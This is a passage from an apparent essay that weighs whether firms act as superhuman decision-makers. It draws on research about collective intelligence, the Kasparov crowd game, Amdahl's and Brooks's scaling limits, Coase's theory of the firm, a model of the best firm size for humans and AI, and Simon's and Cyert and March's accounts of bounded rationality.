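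Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best individual solvers with a team of ten picked at random. The random team scored about two points higher out of a hundred. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random team usually included someone who could move on. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will beat a group of the best solvers.

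*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, attacks both results. The theorem assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver in the population can find an improvement. A large enough random group will contain all the solvers it needs, so it always finds the best solution. The group of the best is drawn from a population so large that every member is a copy of the single best solver, so the group gets stuck wherever that solver does. Thompson pointed out that the result follows almost at once from these assumptions. The theorem therefore tells us very little about hiring.

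One weakness of the simulation is that the heights are random, so a solver that does well on one ring has little advantage on the next. Real expertise carries over to similar problems. When Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) made the heights vary more smoothly around the ring, so that skill did carry over, teams of the best performers could beat the random teams.

The formulas above support a more modest conclusion, that among people of similar ability a firm should prefer those who make different mistakes, because a second person who thinks exactly like the first adds nothing. This does not show that different mistakes can make up for a lack of ability.

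### Measuring the intelligence of groups

Psychologists have also tried to measure how intelligent real groups are. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number, the general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

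Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18%. Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's score on the first factor correlated with its checkers result at 0.52, while the average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, which could easily be chance. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking.

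If this is right, a firm could raise its intelligence by changing how people talk to each other, without hiring anyone cleverer. But when Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed the studies published up to 2019, they found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. When they pooled eight samples, the factor's correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups. A correlation of 0.52 would account for about 27%.

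Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and reported strong support for the factor. They found that how a group worked together predicted it best, followed by its members' skill. Woolley was a co-author, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the analysis included only the team's own studies and left out published ones with mostly conflicting results. In their own experiment, with just 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the data better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, have since analysed a dataset of the same size as Riedl's and concluded that a hierarchy of three factors describes it well.

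It is also unclear how much the factor differs from the members' own intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro cite Bates and Gupta, who found that members' average test scores explained around 80% of the differences between groups.

This dispute matters less than it seems to for the question of whether firms are superhuman, because the factor ranks groups only against other groups. Even if every study had confirmed the factor, we would not know from it whether a good group is better than a good individual.

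Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, come closer to that question, because they compared people working alone with the same people working in pairs. Their 105 pairs of students did better than their members' average on all five tests. The size of the gain varied a lot, though:

| Test | Alone (% correct) | In pairs (% correct) |
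|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a fictional virus from memorised symptoms | 55 | 86 |
| Arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 48 | 70 |
| Choosing a product that fits a customer's wishes | 58 | 74 |
| Completing visual patterns | 69 | 80 |
| Australian geography | 71 | 75 |

In one of the arithmetic puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but a partner who sees that the answer is five cents can prove it in a few seconds, which isn't possible for someone who just knows which Australian state has more people. This may be why pairs gained 22 points on the puzzles and four on geography, and it fits the idea that a group benefits from a good answer only if the others can recognise it. In the virus test, partners could also divide the labour a little by combining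 what each had memorised.

These gains are real but easy to overrate. On several of the tests, students answered each question alone before discussing it, so the pairs had a second chance to think. A pair that just adopted the better partner's answers would also beat the average of the two. The experiment shows that pairs do better than their typical member, but a group would have to do much better than that to be superhuman.

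### The world against one chess player

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Each side made one move every two days, and his opponents, known as the World Team, chose their moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he later said he had put more effort into this game than into any other in his life.

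People cite this game on both sides of the argument. Arbital uses it as evidence that a large group does not play far above the level of its best members. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about scientific collaboration, regards it as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond the reach of any of their members. None of the team's members was as strong as Kasparov, and most were vastly weaker, yet together they played one of the strongest games in history.

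Not all the voters were good players. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. A reader of Nielsen's essay explained why this did little harm. Ignorant votes cancel out as long as the ignorant voters don't agree with each other. A typical position allows about thirty moves, so if half of the voters choose one at random, each move gets less than 2% of the total vote from them. If the other half follow the experts and split between two sensible moves, each of those gets about 25%.

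This explains how the team avoided terrible moves, but not how it found brilliant ones. Nielsen gives much of the credit for those to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who had recently become the United States women's champion and was one of the team's four official advisers. She read the public forum, corresponded with stronger players, and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each, so the team could build on earlier analysis instead of repeating it. Her proposal for the tenth move had never been played in a recorded game, and Kasparov called it a great move. From then until the fiftieth move, the team followed her recommendation every time, including once when the other three advisers agreed on a different move.

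Another of Nielsen's readers, a tournament player, thought that only Krush and a few grandmasters mattered. With a day or more for each move, players can look up openings and try out moves on a board, which removes much of Kasparov's usual advantage. The reader would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters to beat him together under those conditions. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions and a fair number had made significant ones.

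The way the game was lost supports parts of both accounts. Computer analysis has since proved that the position after the fiftieth move was a draw, so the crowd had held the best player in the world level for fifty moves. On move 54, Krush recommended giving up a pawn. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move that would have saved the game. The team followed Krush and lost. It had the right idea in front of it and voted for a different one. (Kasparov also had an unfair advantage, since he had been reading the team's forum.)

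Other games suggest that organisation matters more than numbers. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an online crowd that voted without this kind of coordination. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 29 days in 2024. A year later, 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw. Carlsen had also drawn with an online crowd in 2002, when he was eleven, and beaten one from Norway in 2014. The crowds drew two of these six games against past, present or future world champions and lost the other four.

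Even the 2025 draw is hard to interpret, because anybody with a phone can now consult a chess program much stronger than Carlsen. Carlsen said the crowd had played "very, very sound chess", though perhaps without choosing the most enterprising options, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. This is roughly what one would expect from voting, which removes blunders but also good moves that most people find strange.

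Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an aircraft, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive. It offers no measurements for this, and "usually" may be too strong. But the comparison with Go is a good one, because the parts of a strategic decision depend on each other. Whether a firm should enter a new market depends on its prices, its factories and what its rivals will do, and since each of these affects the others, the firm can't assign them to separate departments and combine the answers. It also can't easily test many strategies. Internal betting markets can pool employees' forecasts of events whose outcomes will soon be known, but Arbital says no comparable method is known for pooling their views on what the company should do.

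## Why adding people makes a firm bigger but not faster

Hiring greatly increases a firm's *throughput*, which is how much work it finishes in a given time, but does very little to reduce its *latency*, which is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. For example, a large company can answer a million customers a day and still take three months to change one sentence of its refund policy.

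Sending data shows the difference. Suppose someone wants to send a friend a terabyte of files (a trillion bytes) and can either post a disk or use an old dial-up telephone line. On the line, the first characters arrive in a fraction of a second, but at 56,000 bits per second the whole terabyte would take about four and a half years. With the disk, nothing arrives for two days, but then all the files arrive together, at an average rate of about 46 million bits per second, more than 800 times that of the line.

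A firm can finish more separate pieces of work by hiring more people, but a single decision still takes at least as long as its approvers need to consider it. Suppose a saleswoman wants to offer an unusual discount, and three managers and a lawyer must approve it in turn. Each needs ten minutes to consider the request, which first waits a day in each inbox, so she gets her answer after about four days. Hiring more managers and lawyers would shorten the waits, but the four approvals would still take at least forty minutes, compared with ten if one person decided alone.

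Firms have ways around this. They can let the saleswoman decide, which makes them as fast as one person but exposes them to her mistakes. They can also do the slow thinking in advance, as an airline does when it writes an emergency plan. Or they can leave the decision to a machine, as trading firms do with programs that buy and sell in far less than a thousandth of a second. That speed is possible only because no human is involved.

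Speed also costs money. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models a hierarchy that minimises the sum of its wage bill and the cost of slow decisions. A firm that has chosen its structure well will still be slower than it could be, because it gives up some speed to save wages. Managers near the bottom should generally have more subordinates than managers near the top, because most managers are near the bottom and large teams save the most wages there.

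### The part of a job that cannot be split

A parallel task, such as checking a pile of invoices, splits into parts that people can do at the same time. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before. Nobody can simulate Thursday's weather before simulating Wednesday's, however many people help.

Most jobs are a mixture. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a formula for how much extra workers speed them up. If a fraction *p* of the job can be split evenly among *N* workers, and the rest has to be done in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

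1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

Suppose a job takes one person 100 days, and 90 of those days are work that can be split.

| Workers | Days needed | Times faster than one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 |

Going from a hundred workers to a thousand saves less than a day. A single worker who did everything ten times as fast would finish in exactly ten days, a couple of hours before the thousand, because a faster worker also speeds up the serial part of the job, which extra workers can't do. A firm of people can hire a thousand workers, but it can't hire anyone who thinks ten times as fast as a capable human, while an AI developer might be able to build a system that does.

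In firms that use AI, human judgment may become the serial part of the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a job as a series of small decisions. The AI can guess what its user wants in most of them, but a fixed share are new enough that a human has to decide. Under these assumptions, a job twice as large needs twice as much human effort. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the size of the job. Liang acknowledges that this result mostly follows from the assumptions. It would not hold if the AI learned enough during the job to stop asking, or pursued goals of its own. So the limit applies to firms where people still make these decisions, and competition may push firms to stop relying on them.

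Amdahl's formula also assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people often use extra capacity to take on a bigger job instead. If the thousand workers take the full 100 days, they can spend ten on the serial part and ninety on the rest, completing 90,000 person-days of the work that can be split. So they can do the original job about ten times as fast, or a job about 900 times as large in the original time. Firms mostly use new staff to do more work, not to finish the same work sooner. A car maker with more engineers can develop more models at once, but each model still takes years.

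### What it costs to work together

Amdahl's formula does not include the time it takes to split up the work. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people who know the project have to stop and teach the newcomers, and everyone then has more colleagues to coordinate with. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred.

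Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that time talking to each colleague. Ten people then have 355 hours a week left for the work itself, twenty have 610, and forty have 820. Forty-one people also have 820, because the newcomer adds 20 hours of work but the others lose 20 hours talking to her. After that the total falls, reaching zero at 81 people.

No sensible firm works like this, since most employees never need to talk to most of the others. Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, studied how organisations avoid it. When two people get in each other's way, a firm can tolerate it, appoint a manager to resolve it, or put the two in separate departments. One of their examples shows why managers alone aren't enough. Suppose one pair in five clashes, a manager can deal with ten clashes, and a manager costs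 half of what a worker produces. A firm with 201 workers has 20,100 pairs and 4,020 clashes, so it needs 402 managers, who cost as much as all the workers produce. Departments solve the problem because the number of clashes then grows only in proportion to the staff.

Staffing data support the idea that departments work. Among 802 Norwegian companies, the number of managers grew as the number of employees raised to the power 0.91, and among 2,759 South Korean companies the exponent was 0.72. A company with ten times the staff therefore had about eight times as many managers in Norway and five times as many in Korea. Yang and colleagues point out that this contradicts the common belief that big organisations need more managers per head. But they counted only managers, not the hours everybody else spends filling in forms and following procedures, which is probably what people mean when they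 complain about bureaucracy.

Departments need someone above them, and each level of management is another place where a message can go wrong. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that these errors limit the size of firms. Suppose every manager has eight subordinates, so that the sixth layer below the chief executive has 262,144 people. If each layer passes on 90% of what the layer above intended, about 53% (0.9⁶) reaches the bottom.

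In Williamson's model, adding a layer to this firm multiplies the workers at the bottom by eight but their useful output by only 7.2. At some point the extra output is worth less than the extra wages. If each manager had 64 subordinates instead of eight, three layers would be enough for the same workforce. With 90% still getting through each layer, 73% would reach the bottom. But each manager would have much less time per subordinate, and if that reduced the share getting through each layer to 80%, only 51% would reach the bottom, slightly less than before.

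The 90% figure is an assumption, but information does get distorted as people pass it on. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, which are recounted in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). Bartlett had people pass on stories and arguments one after another, and found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. When eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, it ended up as a recognisable cat. Reports can be distorted in the same way as they move up a firm. The economist Kenneth Boulding thought that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations were the most likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

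Unlike Bartlett's volunteers, however, employees can often check the original. A chief executive can send the same memo to all 262,144 people at the bottom, and an auditor can visit a factory instead of relying on six layers of managers. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller built a model in which monitoring controls errors and a firm can grow forever without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it because no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. That is true, but people who can see the original don't have to rely on copies.

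They also go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They simulated a boss and an honest, obedient subordinate over 100 rounds of orders and reports, with some random distortion in each. In eight of ten runs, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. But control did not collapse in an earlier version, where the quality of the subordinate's reports was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions. It collapsed only after they raised the quality of the questions to the power 1.2, which made bad questions do disproportionate harm. They had some psychological evidence for the change, but not for the exponent, so I would not put much weight on the result.

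### Why one firm does not employ everyone

Working together takes a lot of time and effort, but the economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because hiring people through the market for each job can cost more. A baker who needs bread delivered could look for a driver every morning, compare prices and agree on terms. It is cheaper to employ a driver under one contract, in which the driver agrees to follow the baker's instructions within certain limits. Coase thought this use of instructions instead of prices was the main difference between a firm and a market. A worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager told him to, not because the price of his labour has changed.

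This raised the opposite question: "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" Coase answered that as a firm grows, each additional transaction may cost more to organise, and its head becomes less likely to put people and materials where they are most useful. Large firms may also have to pay more for some of what they need, such as able managers who would rather run a small business of their own. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

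Brooks and Williamson describe some reasons those internal costs rise. Coase adds that the limit on a firm's size depends on how its internal costs compare with the costs of using the market. A firm with terrible meetings can keep growing if dealing with outside suppliers is even worse.

New technology can raise or lower the limit on a firm's size. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger because it made distant branches easier to manage. But he noted that firms would shrink if it reduced the cost of buying from outsiders more than the cost of managing. AI could likewise make firms larger by helping managers keep track of ten thousand employees, or smaller by finding a reliable contractor in a second.

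### A model of the best firm size

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn Coase's question into a model that covers both humans and AI. They distinguish *competence*, which is how good workers are at their tasks, from *coordination*, which is how well they work with others. In their introductory example, a firm with *m* workers produces, per worker,

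*L* × e^(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1).

Here *L* is the firm's competence and *y* is the average coordination of its workers. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its strength, *φ* (phi), is set at 1.75. The last factor combines what workers gain by building on each other's results with what they lose by dividing their attention among more colleagues. If *y* is below 1, the losses exceed the gains and this factor shrinks as the firm grows.

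Output per worker is highest where the two effects balance. In proportional terms, a small increase in size adds *φ*/(1 + *m*)² through the division of work and takes away (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*) through worse coordination. Setting these equal gives the best size,

*m** = *φ*/(1 − *y*) − 1.

Competence does not appear in this formula. More competent workers produce more in a firm of any size, but they don't make a bigger firm worthwhile.

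Imas and his co-authors start with coders who score 9 at coding, 1 at writing and 0.75 at coordination. Their firm has to write software and document it, so they calculate *L* as the harmonic mean of the firm's average coding and writing scores, which is closer to the lower score. For coders alone, *L* is 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six people. They then add writers, who score 1 at coding, 9 at writing and 0.75 at coordination.

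| Who works together | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Six coders, each alone | 3.6 | 21.8 |
| Six coders in one firm | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Twelve coders in one firm | 4.8 | 57.2 |
| Twelve coders in two firms of six | 5.0 | 59.5 |
| Six coders and six writers in one firm | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| Six coders and six writers in two mixed firms of six | 13.8 | 165.3 |

Twelve coders do better as two firms than as one. Mixing coders with writers helps far more, because average coding and writing skills both become 5 and *L* rises from 1.8 to 5, even though nobody has learned anything new. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. The rocket engineers got the same gain from specialising, and it doesn't change the best size of the firm.

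Next they add two coordinators, who score only 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. Each would produce about 2.4 alone. With one in each mixed firm, the best size rises to seven and total output rises from 165.3 to 182, so each adds more than 8. These two would rank last on a test of individual ability, which would understate their value to the firm.

The next table applies the formula to firms of coders with different levels of coordination.

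| Coordination (*y*) | Best number of coders | Output per coder at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 9.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 10.3 |

Between the last two rows, the firm becomes ten times as large, but each coder produces only 6% more. Just below 1, better coordination mainly makes firms bigger.

When coordination is exactly 1, the formula no longer gives a best size. Above 1, workers gain more from building on each other's results than they lose by dividing their attention, so each extra worker makes all the others more productive. With a coordination of 1.1, for example, a firm of a million workers produces only about twice as much per worker as a firm of a thousand. Competition would still favour the larger firm at every size, until it had sold all that customers wanted to buy.

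Imas and colleagues think human coordination stays below 1 because people have limited attention, can't put everything they know into words, and look after their own careers. Copies of an AI might escape all three limits because they can share a complete record of their work and pursue the same goal, though AI agents still coordinate poorly in practice. In the model, an AI better than every human at every task, but no better than the average human at coordination, would work best in firms of about seven copies. An AI with modest skills but coordination above 1 would take over a large market as one giant firm.

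The paper stresses that these are results of a model, not forecasts, and calls this formula a little "ad hoc". Its numbers can't describe real firms. For 100,000 people to be the best size, their coordination would have to be about 0.99998, and it seems unlikely that the staff of every large company are that close to 1, a threshold no human can cross. More likely, a single number for coordination leaves out the effects of departments and hierarchies, which the model doesn't include. The model also leaves out time. A firm with a coordination above 1 would be enormous and very productive, but the model gives no reason to think it would respond any sooner.

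### How real teams and companies scale

Brooks's claim is easiest to test on software projects, because public archives record who changed which line of code and when. Studies have produced conflicting results. To find out why, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) assembled a very large collection of GitHub projects in *Big Data = Big Insights?*. According to the summary in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), individual productivity fell with team size on a range of measures. Some of their models suggested that productivity rises at first and peaks at 7 or 19 members.

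*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann (2016)* defends the opposite view, that output can grow faster than the team. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of projects. One side studied popular projects with more than fifty active developers, while the other drew 164 projects at random, most of them much smaller. Another study, described in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann (2024)*, looked only at projects with fewer than twenty contributors and found that output grew faster than the team, but that the effect weakened beyond ten members. Both sides may therefore be right about teams of different sizes.

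Open-source projects are also a poor guide to companies. A core team may write up to 90% of the code, while many others fix one small thing and never return. These one-time contributors lower the average contribution per person, even if no time is lost to coordination. The pattern does resemble the "surgical" teams Brooks recommended for companies, in which a few highly skilled programmers make most of the changes and everyone else helps them work as productively as possible.

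For whole companies, Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, analysed the accounts of 31,553 companies listed in the United States and 3,160 in China. Profit grew as assets to the power 0.85 in the United States and 0.83 in China, so an American company with ten times the assets made only about seven times the profit. They worked out from this that companies should grow more and more slowly in percentage terms, and the data fit. An average American company's assets grow roughly as its age to the power 5.8. It doubles in about two and a half years at the age of twenty, but needs almost thirteen years at the age of a hundred. (These are ages in the model, which can differ from a company's real age.)

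This is good evidence that large companies don't pull further ahead of small ones by getting better and better at growing. It is weaker evidence that coordination holds them back, because a company may also earn less on its newest assets if it has already sold to the most eager customers or is holding a lot of cash. Some companies also differ greatly from the average. Apple, for example, grew much faster than the theory predicts.

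### Limits on parallel research

Research should be harder to scale than manufacturing. A second bread factory makes more bread, but a second laboratory that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing, because everyone could already use the first result. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that economists have neglected this difficulty. Their standard models include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but in those models enough researchers working at once could still make technology advance at any speed.

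Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because someone has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many ideas at once, but somebody has to build it first. Trammell calls such tools *parallelisation technology*. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work.

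He thinks the other limit has attracted so little attention because researchers have usually been scarcer. That could change if AI can do the research, since the number of researchers could then grow very fast. A laboratory still could not try everything at once, however many chips it had. An AI model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1, would have two to the power of ten trillion possible versions, and storing them all would take more space than the observable universe. Some steps in an experiment must also wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work.

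How much this would slow progress depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with growth in the number of AI researchers, progress could accelerate as dramatically as the standard models predict. If it falls behind but still improves faster than technology in general, the acceleration comes later. If it improves only fast enough for steady growth, automating research may produce a higher growth rate that stays roughly constant. Trammell expects a technological explosion anyway. He also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies can start with everything the others know. But he regards this as a large one-time gain.

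Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are less worried about bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But faster automation mainly supplies more researchers, and Trammell doubts whether anyone could use them all at once. He suggests testing this by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, to see when the extra agents start repeating each other's work.

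## How rationally corporations decide

A firm that takes months to decide could still be superhuman if its decisions were good enough. The textbook theory of the firm long assumed that they were. In that theory, a firm knows all its options, works out the consequences of each and picks the most profitable.

Herbert Simon, who helped found AI, came to doubt this theory while studying playgrounds. In the mid-1930s, Milwaukee's school board and its public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on what the programme was for, but they kept arguing about how to divide money between maintenance and staff to supervise the children. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*,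 Simon (1978) recalled that they couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. One administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance.

Simon called the general condition *bounded rationality*. People choose sensibly, but within limits of attention, memory, information and time. They don't start with a list of all their options, so they have to search, and they often stop at the first option that is good enough. Simon called this *satisficing*.

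Suppose a manager needs a machine, and suppliers' prices are spread evenly between $80,000 and $120,000. She decides to accept the first quote below $90,000. One quote in four will be that low, so she will need four quotes on average and pay about $85,000. If she holds a quote of $90,000, one more quote has a one-in-four chance of beating it, by $5,000 on average, so it is worth $1,250. Her cutoff is therefore the best one if each quote costs her $1,250 in time and trouble. But she could work that out only if she knew how suppliers' prices were spread. Simon's manager has only a rough idea of a good price, and raises or lowers it as quotes come in.

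### How organisations help, and how they don't

Simon thought large organisations make sense only as ways of coping with these limits. One way they cope is by breaking a problem into pieces that can be finished separately. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) retells Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches each have a thousand parts. The first puts each watch together in one go, and whenever somebody interrupts him, it falls apart and he starts again. The second builds units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when somebody interrupts him he loses only the unit he is working on.

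If the chance of an interruption is 1% at each step, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and the second about 1,170, so the second is roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000. A firm gains in the same way when a department can finish its part of a project and put it aside without anyone having to keep the whole project in mind.

Routines and files help too. A clerk who orders 500 bolts whenever the stock falls below 200 doesn't need to understand the mathematics behind the rule. Simon and three colleagues worked out a rule of this kind for companies with fluctuating orders, which must choose between holding large stocks and constantly changing their output. The exact problem was too hard to compute, so they assumed that every cost followed a simple curve, which made the best rule easy to calculate. They hoped this rule would be good enough in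 practice, where costs are more complicated. Simon reported some agreement that formal rules for reordering had significantly reduced the average stocks of American firms, so a firm can decide better than its staff would unaided.

But people who work on different parts of a problem focus on different things. Simon and DeWitt Dearborn gave executives from one company the same description of a steel firm and asked for its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other seventeen. Manufacturing executives tended to name a problem of internal organisation. The sample was tiny, but the Milwaukee administrators had the same difficulty. When people can't tell how their work affects the organisation's overall goal, they judge that work by a smaller goal they can observe, and this goal differs between departments.

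### The firm that Cyert and March described

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Simon's colleagues Richard Cyert and James March turned these ideas into a detailed account of how companies decide. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists the theory's four main concepts as quasi-resolution of conflict, uncertainty avoidance, problem-driven search and organisational learning.

Cyert and March saw the firm as a coalition of people with conflicting aims, who settle its goals by bargaining. In a furniture company, for example, the sales manager wants many styles in stock so that no customer has to wait, the production manager wants long runs of the same chair, and the finance director wants as little money as possible tied up in unsold furniture. They win one another's agreement with money, authority or promises about policy, then write the bargain into budgets so that they don't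 have to argue about everything again each year. The firm ends up with targets for sales, stock, output, market share and profit, but nobody has checked that it can meet them all at once.

The firm can tolerate this because it mostly attends to one target at a time. When customers complain about delays, it builds up stock. Six months later the finance director complains about cash, and it runs the stock down. No one calculates how much cash a shorter delay is worth. The firm also avoids predictions where it can. It reacts to events as they come, and it makes the future more predictable through long contracts and the customs of its trade.

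As long as the furniture maker meets its targets, it doesn't look for better ways to work. When it misses one, managers first look for solutions close to the symptom and to what they already do. If chair sales fall, they look at the price of chairs and the people who sell them. If that fails, they search more widely, and often cut the budget of the department least able to defend itself. They stop when they find something that seems likely to bring the firm back to its target.

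Firms also adjust their targets. In Cyert and March's model, next year's target is a weighted average of this year's target, this year's result and the results of similar firms. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a firm aimed for a profit margin of 10% and made 6%, while similar firms made 8%, its new target is 5 + 1.8 + 1.6, or 8.4%. If results don't change, the target falls to 7.6% the year after and eventually settles at 6.8%. The gap between the firm's target and its result then shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.8, even though its performance hasn't improved.

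In good years, a firm like this pays some people more than it needs to and tolerates some waste, which Cyert and March called *organisational slack*. In bad years, it finds savings that a firm that always maximised its profit would already have made.

Cyert and March tested part of their theory in a department store by turning a buyer's rules for setting prices into a computer program. The program predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices to the cent. This is impressive evidence that the buyer followed a routine, but it covers only one kind of decision in one department. Most of the other evidence came from case studies of single decisions. Simon said that almost all of these fitted the theory, but admitted that nobody knew how to use them to test it formally.

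In 1972, March, Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen proposed a less orderly picture, the garbage can model. It was meant for organisations such as universities, where goals are vague and people come and go. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision arrive largely independently, and what gets decided depends on which of them happen to coincide. For example, someone who has just bought a computer system looks for a problem it could solve. In their simulations, people often made a decision before any problem was attached to it, or after the difficult problems had been shifted to another decision, so decisions did not usually solve problems. The model probably suits universities better than factories, though it may also describe quite a few strategy meetings.

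### Two tests of a decision-maker

None of this shows how a firm's decisions compare with another decision-maker's. A firm that satisfices might still decide better than any observer could. Yudkowsky uses two tests for this comparison, both relative to an observer.

A decision-maker is *epistemically efficient* if an observer can't predict the direction of its errors. A builder who always finishes later than he promised fails this test, because his customers can improve on his estimates by adding a month. A builder who is early as often as he is late may pass, even if his estimates are often far off.

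A decision-maker is *instrumentally efficient* relative to an observer if that observer can't find a better strategy for the same goal. The best chess programs are efficient relative to every human. If a grandmaster thinks such a program has made a bad move, the grandmaster has most likely missed something.

According to Arbital, corporations fail both tests, although the share prices of large corporations pass the first. These results are compatible because a share price is an estimate about a firm made by investors, not by the firm itself. Suppose an airline's shares trade at $50 and an investor has good reason to think they will soon be worth $60. She and others with the same information buy shares, and the price rises until there is no easy profit left. Anyone who can predict an error in the price can therefore profit by trading on it, and that trading helps remove the error.

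Now suppose that the airline announces a foolish plan and its shares fall to $44. The new price may accurately estimate what the airline is worth with that plan. An investor who sees that the plan is foolish can sell her shares or try to buy enough of the airline to replace its management, but she can't trade against the plan itself. Buying that much of the airline is expensive and usually means paying well above the market price. Smaller mistakes can last for years because correcting them would cost an outsider more than it would bring in.

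Arbital adds that people can often see a better strategy for a corporation than the one it is following. Outsiders can be too quick to believe this, because they forget their own recommendations that would have failed and rarely know what the managers know. Supporting the claim requires cases in which somebody has measured the difference between the two strategies.

### Betting on the firm's own future

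Internal prediction markets directly test a firm's forecasts. Employees trade securities whose value depends on a future event. For example, a security might pay $1 if a product launches by June and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents then implies about a 30% chance of a launch by June, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. Ford already paid experts to forecast its weekly sales. It let employees in marketing, engineering and design trade on the sales of six models over thirteen weeks. The market's average squared error was 25% lower than the experts', so a typical error was about 13% smaller. In the paper's 2013 draft, the probability that luck would produce so large a difference was about one in ten, so the Ford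 result on its own is only suggestive. But the markets also beat expert judgment at the other two firms.

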